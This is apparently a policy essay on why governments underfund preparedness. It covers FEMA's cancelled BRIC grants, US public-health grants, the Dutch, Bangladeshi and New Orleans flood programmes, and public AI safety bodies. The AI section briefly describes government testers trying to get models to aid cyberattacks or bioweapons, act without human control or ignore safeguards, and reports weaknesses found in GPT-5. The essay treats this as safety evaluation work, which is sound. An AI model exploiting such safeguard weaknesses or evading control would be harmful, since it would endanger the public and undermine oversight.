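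Reopening applications did not quickly bring money to towns. GAO found that FEMA made no BRIC awards from April 2025 to March 2026. In North Carolina, where the cancellation had stalled $200 million of grants, the state justice department said in March that no money had arrived, according to WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026). A lapse in funding for the Department of Homeland Security caused further delay. During the lapse, FEMA staff could still support grants for the football World Cup but not BRIC, according to the Oregon Department of Emergency Management's *Following Pushback from Oregon Officials, Federal BRIC Mitigation Funding Resuming* (2026).

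By early November 2026, FEMA had still not approved any of California's pending BRIC projects that year, emergency management sources told CBS News. Southern California alone was waiting for more than $191 million. FEMA had invited further applications that autumn, but there appear to be no public reports of awards from the $1 billion offered in March. FEMA accepted GAO's recommendations in September and said it was looking for ways to speed up reviews.

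Delay can make a good project ineligible for FEMA funding. Currie said that some projects had doubled in cost, and some California communities abandoned theirs. If the cost of a flood wall doubles and its benefits stay the same, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.8 falls to 0.9, below FEMA's minimum. The return of the 7% discount rate, four days after the cancellation, may also have lowered the ratios of projects still waiting.

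### Mitigation grants after disasters

The court case did not cover FEMA's older Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, which a state normally requests when it asks for a major disaster declaration. The president can approve disaster relief but refuse the mitigation money. By March 2026 Trump had not approved any request for mitigation money for a year, and FEMA refused Oregon's request that year.

Projects that already had funding through the programme also stalled. In El Dorado County, California, staff had spent three years preparing to help more than 500 households protect their homes from wildfire, but FEMA had left their plan unanswered for over a year, according to NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026). NPR obtained internal documents showing that FEMA owed communities almost $10 billion, most of it for relief, so the administration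 was not simply favouring relief over preparedness.

The slowdown coincided with a rule that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem introduced in June 2025, requiring her office to review spending above $100,000. Noem told a House hearing in March 2026 that the rule covered contracts but not grants, although NPR reports that it covered all grants above that amount. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, complained at the hearing that a $2.5 million wildfire mitigation grant in his district had been waiting for her signature since June and that his inquiries had gone unanswered. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, said that $80 million of relief for her state had arrived on the day of the hearing, one day after a Republican senator from the state criticised Noem in public. These accounts come from Roll Call's *Lawmakers criticize Kristi Noem over delayed FEMA decisions* (2026). The contrast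 is what one would expect if late relief were more embarrassing than late mitigation, but two cases cannot show that complaints about relief generally get faster results.

Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, ended the review rule in April, and larger sums followed in the autumn. In late October FEMA offered $400 million for flood mitigation and awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants, according to *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience* (Lawrence, 2026). A month later it approved more than $1 billion for Public Assistance and $383 million to reduce future risk, according to *US approves disaster recovery funding across 48 states* (Report.az, 2026). Public Assistance was less than three times the mitigation total in that batch, down from more than thirty times in the September batch.

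This is an improvement for the towns that received money, but it is not evidence that the president had begun approving new requests, because FEMA can keep paying for mitigation under earlier approvals for years. The September batch, for example, included a safe room in Oklahoma that Tulsa Today links to a 2024 fire.

### What the law could and could not protect

The law protected the money Congress had already dedicated to BRIC. Without the injunction, FEMA would probably have spent about $4 billion of it on relief. The states won because Congress had written specific duties into several laws, including a minimum for each state and an annual amount FEMA had to offer. A general instruction to encourage mitigation would have been much harder to enforce.

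Future funding had weaker protection. FEMA added nothing to the set-aside between March 2025 and April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and this is difficult to challenge because the 2018 act uses the word "may". For every $10 billion of eligible relief grants in that period, mitigation could have received another $600 million. Congress could prevent this by making the set-aside compulsory.

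Stearns also could not make FEMA choose a particular project, and he left the agency free to reject any application or replace BRIC with a different mitigation programme. A court can order an agency to stop dismantling a programme much more easily than it can order the agency to run it well, with enough staff to review hundreds of applications.

### The counties that lost money

A CBS News investigation found that two thirds of the counties that lost BRIC money had voted for Trump in 2024. Trump won more than four fifths of all American counties, so the cuts fell on his counties less often than a random selection would have, although CBS News describes the effect on his supporters as disproportionate. The result gives no sign that the administration chose projects to punish its opponents, but suggests that it was willing to cancel protection for many of its own voters.

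That is consistent with the view that politicians expect little punishment for cutting preparedness, but other explanations are plausible. Trump could not run for president again. His officials associated BRIC with Biden's climate policy, even though Trump had signed the 2018 act himself. They also let relief payments fall behind, which should have been riskier than cutting preparedness if they were mainly thinking about votes.

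The counties' 2024 votes also cannot show how residents reacted to a decision made in 2025. The November 2026 midterm elections offer a better test. When FEMA cancelled BRIC, about 1,240 projects had an award and about 700 did not, in some cases only because a permit had taken longer. Researchers could compare how the Republican vote changed in otherwise similar counties from the two groups. A small difference would be hard to interpret, however, because most of the cancelled projects were still only plans, and many residents may never have known about them.

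## 2020 to 2026: Whether a crisis brings lasting investment

BRIC had so much money partly because the pandemic had put every state under a disaster declaration, yet FEMA cancelled it within five years. That is discouraging for anyone who expects a bad enough disaster to end underinvestment in preparedness. COVID-19 is the largest recent test of that expectation, since it killed more than a million Americans after years of warnings.

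### Warnings and spending before 2020

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. That year, American officials also rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which an imaginary virus killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise exposed shortages of money and supplies and confusion over who was in charge. Many countries held similar exercises but often did not follow them with stockpiles or vaccine capacity, according to *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks.

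Two earlier coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, had also shown the danger. Yet *The allocation of $105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* found that coronavirus research received only $0.5 billion of the $105 billion in infectious disease grants it examined from 2000 to 2017. By August 2020, the same researchers had counted $1.6 billion for COVID-19 research.

### Testing the claim of panic and neglect

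Public health experts call this pattern a cycle of panic and neglect. The journal editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025) describes governments as spending heavily during an outbreak and withdrawing the money once the threat subsides. If this is right, preparedness budgets should rise after each outbreak and then fall back.

American grants to state and local health departments are a good test of whether a crisis brings lasting investment because they span several outbreaks. The grants grew out of the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*. They pay for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency staff, and most of the money now comes through the Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

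The early figures in the table come from an appendix to CDC's *Public Health Preparedness* and the latest from CDC budget tables. CDC's *FY2013 PHEP Funding* gives the 2013 figure, and HSToday, a security news site, gives the 2016 figure. The emergency sums come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Regular state and local preparedness money | Emergencies, with emergency money that CDC received or managed |
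|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | Attacks and anthrax letters of 2001 |
| 2003 | $1,039 million | SARS |
| 2006 | $823 million | |
| 2009 | $747 million | H1N1 flu: $2.0 billion |
| 2013 | $584 million (awards only) | |
| 2016 | $651 million | Ebola, 2014–2015: $1.8 billion; Zika, 2016: $394 million |
| 2020 | $675 million | COVID-19: more than $65 billion by 2024 |
| 2024 | $735 million | |
| 2026 | $735 million | |
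| 2027 (president's request) | $350 million | |

The series is not fully consistent. The figures up to 2009 include some smaller programmes, and the 2003 peak includes extra money for smallpox. Awards are also lower than appropriations. In fiscal 2024, for example, CDC awarded $654 million of the $735 million appropriated.

The regular budget does not follow the predicted cycle. It rose after the attacks of 2001, then declined for about a decade despite the H1N1 pandemic. It recovered slowly from 2013, and COVID-19 had little effect on it. Between 2020 and 2023 Congress raised the grants by 9%, while consumer prices rose by about 18%. By 2024 the grants bought roughly 55% less than in 2002.

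Emergency money fits the claim much better. By September 2024 CDC had awarded $59.6 billion in COVID-19 grants to state, tribal and local agencies, about eighty years' worth of the regular preparedness grants. Much of this money was temporary. Congress gave CDC's programme for tracking diseases by their genes more than $1.7 billion in 2021, compared with a regular budget of $40 million, according to Trust for America's Health (2024), a group that campaigns for public health funding. In 2026 the programme's regular budget was $43 million. A five-year, $5 billion programme to strengthen health departments ends in November 2027, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the departments may then have no money for the staff they hired.

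An emergency can even reduce regular preparedness funding. In 2016, while Congress spent seven months debating President Obama's request for Zika funding, CDC took about $44 million from state and local preparedness grants to begin its response.

CDC's total core budget grew by 9% in fiscal 2022 and 11% in 2023, and it has stayed near $9.2 billion since. But prices have risen about as much since 2021, so COVID-19 brought no lasting increase in what CDC can buy. Its capacity has probably shrunk. By May 2026, CDC had about 28% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

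Hospitals have fared worse than health departments. Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that federal grants for hospital preparedness fell consistently between 2003 and 2018. The grants were worth $240 million in 2026, according to the operating plan of ASPR (2026), the agency that runs them. The president proposed abolishing them in his 2027 budget, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). He also asked Congress to cut the health department grants by 52%, as he had the year before, when Congress refused.

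The decline does not prove underinvestment. Some of the money in 2002 and 2003 bought equipment that health departments did not need to buy again every year. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports that the federal health department does not collect information on whether states can meet its preparedness standards, so no one knows how far the country's readiness fell. International claims of underinvestment have a similar weakness. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* notes that many of them rely on World Bank estimates of what a preparedness system would cost. Those estimates do not show what an additional dollar of spending would return.

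### The Pandemic Fund and the World Health Organization

In response to COVID-19, governments created the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. In February 2026 the fund allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects, bringing its grants over three rounds to $1.4 billion, less than a sixth of what countries had requested (Pandemic Fund, 2026). At a pledging event in 2024 it had reached $982 million of its $2 billion target, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. WHO and the World Bank had estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international money, far more than the fund has granted.

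WHO's own budget fell. In May 2025 its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiations, and in the same week approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). That was about 15% less than the $4.97 billion base budget for the previous two years, which Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal* reports. WHO had originally planned to spend $5.3 billion. When the assembly ended, WHO still lacked $1.7 billion of the smaller budget, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026, and governments warned that the losses were weakening its ability to respond to crises, according to Health Policy Watch.

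Fading attention only partly explains these cuts. The United States, WHO's largest donor, withdrew for political reasons, while the remaining members raised their membership fees by 20%. Some improvements in preparedness made after earlier epidemics have also lasted. When a rare type of Ebola broke out in central Africa in 2026, scientists there could quickly share the virus's genetic sequence. *The Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Emergency and the erosion of global health security* attributes this to preparedness work since the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, although it also blames funding disruptions for making outbreaks more likely.

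### Birkland's theory of focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the best-known account of why some disasters change policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, or that reveals a risk of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Officials therefore cannot keep the problem quiet, and people who already wanted a change can point to the event as proof that it is needed.

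In Birkland's account, an event draws attention, groups mobilise around it and discuss possible remedies, and the government may then adopt one. The process can fail at any step. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake mitigation. Hurricanes had no such community, so each one mostly renewed the demand for relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he added that governments can pass a law after a disaster without learning anything from it, perhaps because they need to be seen to act.

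The theory explains attention better than it explains funding. Birkland mainly measured news coverage and debate in Congress, but a law can pass quickly and then see its budget shrink for twenty years. A pandemic also fits his definition poorly, because it lasts for years and harms almost everyone. The three programmes below each began with an event that fits it much better. All three brought major investment, which has lasted for decades in the Netherlands and Bangladesh.

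### The Dutch Delta programme

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned since the 1930s that the dikes were too low and already had plans for closing off the estuaries. Within three weeks the government appointed a commission, and in 1958 parliament passed the Delta Act, which authorised a system of dams, dikes and storm barriers. The last major barrier opened in 1997. The usual estimate of the total cost is about €5 billion, though it mixes prices from different decades.

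The commission asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. His method, in simplified form, was to keep building until the next bit of height cost as much as the flood losses it would avoid. This is the marginal test that most American estimates leave out. If an extra metre costs *k*, height reduces the yearly chance of a flood at a proportional rate *a* per metre, a flood would cost *V* and the discount rate is *r*, the best yearly flood probability is:

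*p* = (*k* × *r*) ÷ (*a* × *V*)

Suppose that each extra metre of dike height costs €100 million and divides the yearly chance of a flood by ten, which makes *a* about 2.3, and that a flood would cost €50 billion. At a 3% discount rate, the country should build until the yearly chance is about 1 in 38,000. At 7%, it should stop at about 1 in 16,000, which makes the dikes only 37 centimetres lower. When a flood would be this expensive, the choice of discount rate hardly affects how high to build.

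The government adopted a standard under which defences on the most populous part of the coast must withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. In 1996, parliament put such standards into law and required regular inspections. A dike that fails inspection must be repaired, even if nobody remembers the last flood. Regional water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, maintain most of the dikes and levy their own taxes to pay for the work. In 2012, the national government added a Delta Fund, which provides more than €1 billion a year.

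These arrangements do not guarantee that the work is up to date. In 2011 about a third of the main defences failed to meet the standard. River floods also renewed the pressure in 1993 and 1995, when about 250,000 people had to leave their homes.

Dutch sea defences held in December 2013, when a storm brought some of the highest water levels since 1953. This is stronger evidence that they work than the fact that nobody in the Netherlands has died in a flood from the sea since 1953, because a coast with a 1% yearly chance of flooding would have an even chance of going 70 years without a flood.

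### Bangladesh's cyclone shelters and warnings

The cyclone of November 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. Anger at the government's slow response helped a Bengali party win the national election a month later, and the country became independent as Bangladesh in 1971. The new government and the Red Cross soon set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, which trains villagers to spread warnings and help their neighbours reach safety. It now has about 76,000 volunteers.

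Bangladesh built shelters more slowly. It had only a few hundred when another cyclone killed about 138,000 people in 1991. Foreign donors and the government then built thousands more, most of which serve as schools for the rest of the year. Villages therefore have a reason to want a shelter even if no cyclone comes, and schools have a reason to maintain it.

Deaths fell sharply. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed between 3,400 and 4,300 people in 2007, and Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 50 in Bangladesh in 2020. Some of the fall has other causes, such as better forecasts, rising incomes and luck, since Sidr came ashore near low tide and partly over mangrove forest. But a survey of households after the 1991 cyclone by Bern and colleagues (1993) gives direct evidence that shelter works. It found that 22% of the people who did not reach a concrete or brick building died, while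 everyone who reached one survived.

The full cost is hard to give. The government's 2009 climate strategy put its investment in disaster protection at more than $10 billion over 35 years, but this includes river embankments and flood control. The shelters cost much less. In 2014 the World Bank approved $375 million to build 552 and improve another 450, along with roads to reach them. No single protected fund has paid for all this. Donors provided much of the construction money, and the volunteers cost little.

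### New Orleans after two hurricanes

Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, and Congress authorised new levees within weeks. The Army Corps of Engineers expected to finish them in about 13 years, but the work depended on yearly appropriations, and lawsuits and design changes delayed it further. When Hurricane Katrina struck 40 years after Betsy, the Corps did not expect to finish until 2015.

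After Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,300 people, Congress paid for a new system of levees, floodwalls, pumps and barriers, mostly through large emergency appropriations. The Army Corps of Engineers spent about $14.5 billion on the system and completed most of the work by 2011. Because Congress provided most of the money at the start, the Corps did not have to compete for it every year after attention had faded. Louisiana voters also approved a constitutional amendment in 2006 to replace separate local levee boards with regional authorities whose members needed relevant expertise.

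New Orleans's levees held when Hurricane Ida struck in 2021, while the storm surge flooded LaPlace, a nearby town outside the system. Ida only partly tested the levees, because its surge on the city's eastern side was lower than Katrina's. Congress also chose a modest standard for the system, protection against a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year, which is the level that federal flood insurance requires. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 39%, compared with 0.5% under the Dutch 1-in-10,000 standard.

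It is also too soon to call the investment lasting. The ground is sinking, and in 2019 the Corps warned that the levees could fall below the standard as early as 2023 without further work. Raising them again depends on new federal and local money.

### What separates lasting from fading investment

The table compares these cases with the American health grants.

| Case | Protected money | Binding standard | Repeated events | Organised supporters | Result |
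|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands after 1953 | Local water taxes; national fund from 2012 | Yes | Yes | Water boards, engineers | Sustained for 70 years |
| Bangladesh after 1970 and 1991 | No | No | Yes | Volunteers, donors, villages | Sustained for 50 years |
| New Orleans after 1965 | No | No | Yes | Local levee boards | Unfinished after 40 years |
| New Orleans after 2005 | Most of the cost at the start | Yes, for insurance | Yes | Regional levee authorities | Built; upkeep uncertain |
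| US health grants after 2001 | No | No | Yes | Health departments, campaigners | Slow decline |

Repeated disasters cannot be enough to bring lasting investment, because all five cases had them. A dedicated fund does not guarantee it either. The US Public Health Emergency Fund held only $56,508 in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2010, Congress created another fund for public health and disease prevention, with automatic yearly money, but then repeatedly used that money for other things. As of 2024, the fund was due to lose $12.95 billion of its original $33 billion by 2029, according to Trust for America's Health. A newer reserve for outbreaks has done better. Congress set it up in 2018, after H1N1, Ebola and Zika, and it had $541 million available in March 2026.

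A legal standard seems more powerful, at least when someone has to inspect the work and someone else has to pay for repairs. The American health standards are weaker because states do not have to meet them. But a standard is not essential, since Bangladesh sustained its programme without a comparable one.

Every case, including the failures, had organised supporters, but their power varied. Dutch water boards can levy taxes, whereas American health departments can only lobby for funding. Lobbying may have helped protect the grants from the cut proposed for 2026, but it has not restored their earlier value.

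The type of preparedness may matter as much as any of these institutions. Emergency money suits levees much better than disease surveillance, because a levee keeps working for years after politicians lose interest in it, while a laboratory stops working soon after its staff leave. Bangladesh's volunteer program also relies on people, but it is a partial exception because volunteers need training and equipment but not salaries.

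### The disasters after which nobody built

All these comparisons suffer from a selection problem. The Dutch and Bangladeshi programmes are famous because they succeeded, and disasters that led to no lasting investment attract fewer studies. Suppose that 100 countries suffer great floods and 20 of them keep investing for decades. A researcher who studied only those 20, and found that 15 had a protected fund, might conclude that the fund was the reason. But if 60 of the other 80 also had one, the share is 75% in both groups, and countries with a fund were no more likely to keep investing.

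A better study would track what each government spent in the 20 years after every disaster above a certain size. Until someone does this, the most useful evidence comes from cases where similar disasters had different results. The storm that flooded the Netherlands in 1953 also killed 307 people in England. In 1954 an official inquiry recommended a barrier across the Thames, but Parliament did not authorise one until 1972, and it came into use in 1982.

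The size of the shock may explain the difference better than institutions do, although COVID-19 does not fit that pattern. The Netherlands lost six times as many people as England, from a much smaller population, and Katrina was far deadlier than Betsy. But COVID-19 killed many times more people than all four of these disasters together, and the regular American preparedness grants still failed to keep up with inflation.

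## 2023 to June 2026: Public AI safety capacity before the large incidents

Public AI safety capacity consists of the staff, testing facilities, monitoring and emergency arrangements that let governments detect and respond to dangerous AI behaviour or misuse. Like the laboratories that American health grants support, it depends on keeping skilled people. If governments neglect disaster preparedness because it wins few votes, they might also keep this capacity small until AI does serious and visible harm. Britain, the United States and the European Union provide some early evidence, because all three set up AI safety bodies before any such harm occurred.

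### What the public bodies do

Testing is the most developed part of the work. Before a company releases a model, government researchers try to get it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, act without human control, or ignore its safeguards. They report what they find, and the company decides what to fix, but the tests cannot show that a model is safe. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how British testers avoid typing secrets into a company's computers by asking about a harmless virus. A model that can give detailed laboratory advice about that virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

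Monitoring covers models already in use, including foreign ones. Emergency arrangements are mostly the responsibility of older agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other essential systems from hackers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has by far the largest budget for testing. It reports funding of £66 million a year, or close to $90 million, and has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

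The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's total budget at about $15 million because it also has half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which makes a third of the budget temporary.

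Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office can enforce a law, the AI Act, with fines and, from August 2026, compulsory access to models. Its staff also handle research policy and promote AI, so only some of them count as safety capacity.

| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's |
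| EU AI Office | No extra money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |

The EU staff figures come from the Commission's answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The American comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

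The AI Office reached its planned size slowly. In early 2024 the Commission told member states that it would need about 100 people and no additional budget (Euronews, 2024). By May 2024 the plan was for 140 (Eunews, 2024), a number the office passed only in 2026. The two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 people between them that summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission hoped to add about 40 in 2027, but the posts advertised in its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) are one-year contracts that depend on budgets not yet agreed. The office can also buy outside expertise, as it did with a €9 million tender for technical help (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025).

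### Comparing public bodies with AI companies

All these sums are far smaller than what AI companies spend. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. At that rate, OpenAI spent the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in little more than a day.

The comparison shows how hard it is for a government to hire the same people and rent the same computers as AI companies, but it is a poor measure of underinvestment. Most of the $5 billion went towards making models more capable, and testing a model costs much less than building one. The public spending figures also leave out free access to models and, in Britain, most of the value of the supercomputers. It would be fairer to compare public spending on testing with the companies' own spending on safety testing, but companies rarely publish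 that figure.

IFP estimated CAISI's budget needs from the tasks the administration has given it. It estimated the staff needed for each task, allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, and added computing, contracts and overheads. By this estimate, a limited centre would cost $26 million a year and one able to do everything would cost $84 million. The method is reasonable for planning a budget, but like the World Bank's estimates for pandemic preparedness, it does not show what an additional dollar would achieve. IFP calls the larger budget an exceptional return on investment, but it supports this by comparing the cost with that of a fighter jet, without estimating the benefit.

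If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, it would spend about $350 million a year. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its total public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, and the US federal budget is about $7 trillion. IFP puts the US equivalent at $850 million, which looks too high. CAISI receives less than a twentieth of even the $350 million.

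### Who has argued from disasters to AI

Few people appear to have applied the full argument about disaster politics to AI. In Good Authority, Malhotra extended his and Healy's result to pandemics but did not discuss AI. He argued that American politicians had little reason to prepare for a pandemic because voters do not reward readiness.

The most explicit version is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, which starts from the "preparedness paradox". When preparations prevent a disaster, people who know little about them conclude that the threat was never real and the money was wasted, but if disaster strikes because preparations were inadequate, people look for someone to blame for negligence. The post treats this mainly as a failure of communication, partly because the public misjudges how much experts knew beforehand.

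If voters blame leaders for poor preparation, leaders should want to prepare, at least against harms likely to occur before the next election. Communication may also be too simple a remedy, because telling voters more about the danger would not help if they doubt the politician who proposes a project, as in Gailmard and Patty's model.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may happen until an AI system frightens or hurts people, and that "there might be a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI" afterwards. His prediction is close to Birkland's theory of focusing events, but it concerns how Congress behaves and does not depend on voters preferring relief.

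### Which explanations carry over

AI testing fits the idea that voters do not see preparedness. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. Getting past a safeguard does not by itself give anyone a weapon, but testing bodies exist to find such weaknesses, and few voters can have heard about these. AISI often keeps its findings private for security and commercial reasons. In the United States, the administration reportedly went further and told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which prompted a senator's inquiry (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The instruction may not have covered all evaluations, since NIST lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in the middle of that month.

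Bueno de Mesquita's model of counterterrorism also applies more fully here than to floods, because someone planning a cyberattack can switch from an AI model that governments have tested to one they have not. The counterterrorism model therefore predicts that governments will spend too much on visible measures, such as summits and published safety promises, and too little on general monitoring.

A harm that did not happen is even harder to observe. After a storm, engineers can measure how high the water rose against a levee, but when a company fixes a flaw in a model, nobody learns whether a criminal would have used it. This does not necessarily lead to underinvestment. In Fishman and Klunover's model, politicians may act more readily when the need for action stays hidden, unless voters are suspicious.

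Distrust also affects AI testing, but in a different form. Testing involves no large construction contracts, so voters have less reason to fear kickbacks, but they may suspect that testers serve the companies whose cooperation they need. TIME reports that British officials asked for the models' "weights", the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but dropped the request after the companies resisted, preferring to stay on good terms with them. Other voters may suspect that safety is an excuse for regulation. The clearest evidence of distrust so far comes from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the White House's hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic, another leading AI company.

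Moral hazard has a weaker parallel in AI safety, because no law commits the government to paying 75% of the damage from an AI accident. The nearest equivalent is that much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Suppose $1 million of extra testing would avoid $10 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear 5%. The company would save only $500,000, so it would lose money on the testing even though society would gain. This supports public testing or stronger liability, but it doesn't explain why governments spend too little.

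Governments spend little on AI safety partly because other countries share the benefits. If AISI finds a flaw in an American model, users everywhere benefit from the repair. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, calls AI safety work "a global public good", so each government has a reason to let others pay. This cannot fully explain the low spending, because the United States is home to most of the companies and has a larger economy than Britain, yet spends about a sixth as much.

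Budget rules also affect AI preparedness, though differently from disaster preparedness. American disaster relief avoided the spending caps because Congress could designate it an emergency. AI has no comparable relief fund, but its preparedness money still has to fit within ordinary limits. In June 2026 some House members wanted to authorise more money for CAISI through the AI Security and Innovation Act. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stopped their amendments because the Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling.

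Such limits reflect choices that Congress could change. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows that Congress added $663 million to the agency's 2026 budget for projects chosen by individual members, 66 times what it allowed for CAISI. Some of the projects may be excellent, but the contrast fits the view that politicians favour spending their constituents can see.

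### How AI differs from floods

FEMA can estimate the return on raising a house because it has records of earlier floods. For a catastrophic AI accident, nobody has a reliable yearly probability, a typical loss or an estimate of how much testing would reduce either. The usual benefit-cost ratio therefore cannot be calculated. Analysts can still ask how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost:

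break-even reduction in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ harm if the event happens

For CAISI at $84 million a year, the result depends almost entirely on the harm one assumes.

| Assumed harm | Reduction in yearly risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.4 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.84 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.084 percentage points |

The calculation does not show that CAISI would reduce the risk by 0.084 percentage points, although a reduction of about 1 chance in 1,200 sounds easy to achieve if a $100 billion accident is at all likely. People can justify almost any budget by assuming a larger catastrophe, or reject it by assuming that testing does nothing. Underinvestment in AI safety is therefore much harder to prove than underinvestment in flood buyouts.

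The worst possible harm from AI might also be too large for relief. A president can win back some votes by sending money to a flooded county, so failing to prepare hurts him less politically. No payment could win back votes after a catastrophe that killed much of the population. In that respect, politicians have more reason to prevent an extreme AI disaster than an ordinary flood. But voters have no experience of such events, and neither survivors nor politicians could learn from one as the Dutch learned from the 1953 flood. Smaller incidents, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, are more like ordinary disasters because governments can respond and repair the damage.

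AI companies also pay for part of the preparedness. They test their own models and give governments free access to them, whereas in flood defence no industry builds most of a town's levee and then lets officials inspect it. This could reduce the need for public money, but it also gives the companies a lot of influence over the rest of the preparedness. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. Flood defence has lobbies too, but they rarely have so much money relative to the public budget.

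The low cost should make AI safety capacity easier to fund. An $84 million budget is about 0.6% of what the Army Corps spent on the New Orleans levees after Katrina. A minister or a few members of Congress could find that much without a campaign for public support. But unlike a levee, a testing team must keep updating its methods. IFP suggests that some tests could run for many years without major changes, but this seems optimistic because models improve so quickly.

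### Public support and public priorities

Polls show wide support for AI safety rules. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. Some 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

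Neither question is about paying for a testing centre. A respondent can support rules while believing that companies will bear the cost, and "safety" is hard to oppose. The disaster surveys have the same weakness. Gilens and colleagues found strong support for prevention but could not show that this support decided many votes.

Polls about which problems matter most give a very different impression. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, and in 2025 about 1% or fewer named anything to do with advancing technology. People usually name only one or two problems, and hardly anyone would name flood defences either. But the result suggests that a candidate could ignore AI safety without losing many votes, even when most voters agreed with its supporters.

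These results came before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed a new ability to carry out cyberattacks and drew much wider attention to the risks. If AI became much more important to voters during 2026, that would weaken the explanation that capacity stays small because few voters care. The best poll would ask people to rank AI safety against issues such as prices and health care, then ask whether they would vote for another party over it.

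### Three predictions

If the politics of AI safety resembles that of disasters, three things should follow.

1. **Before visible harm, public capacity stays small despite favourable polls.** For the United States, IFP's estimates provide a rough measure. The prediction would fail if Congress gave CAISI something close to $84 million a year before AI had caused widely felt harm.
2. **Money arrives after visible harm and favours response.** Most of the new money should go to emergency teams, repairs and defence against the kind of attack that has just happened, and much less to testing future models for other dangers.
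3. **The money later fades.** Five years after its peak, funding should have fallen in real terms, unless another incident has renewed attention.

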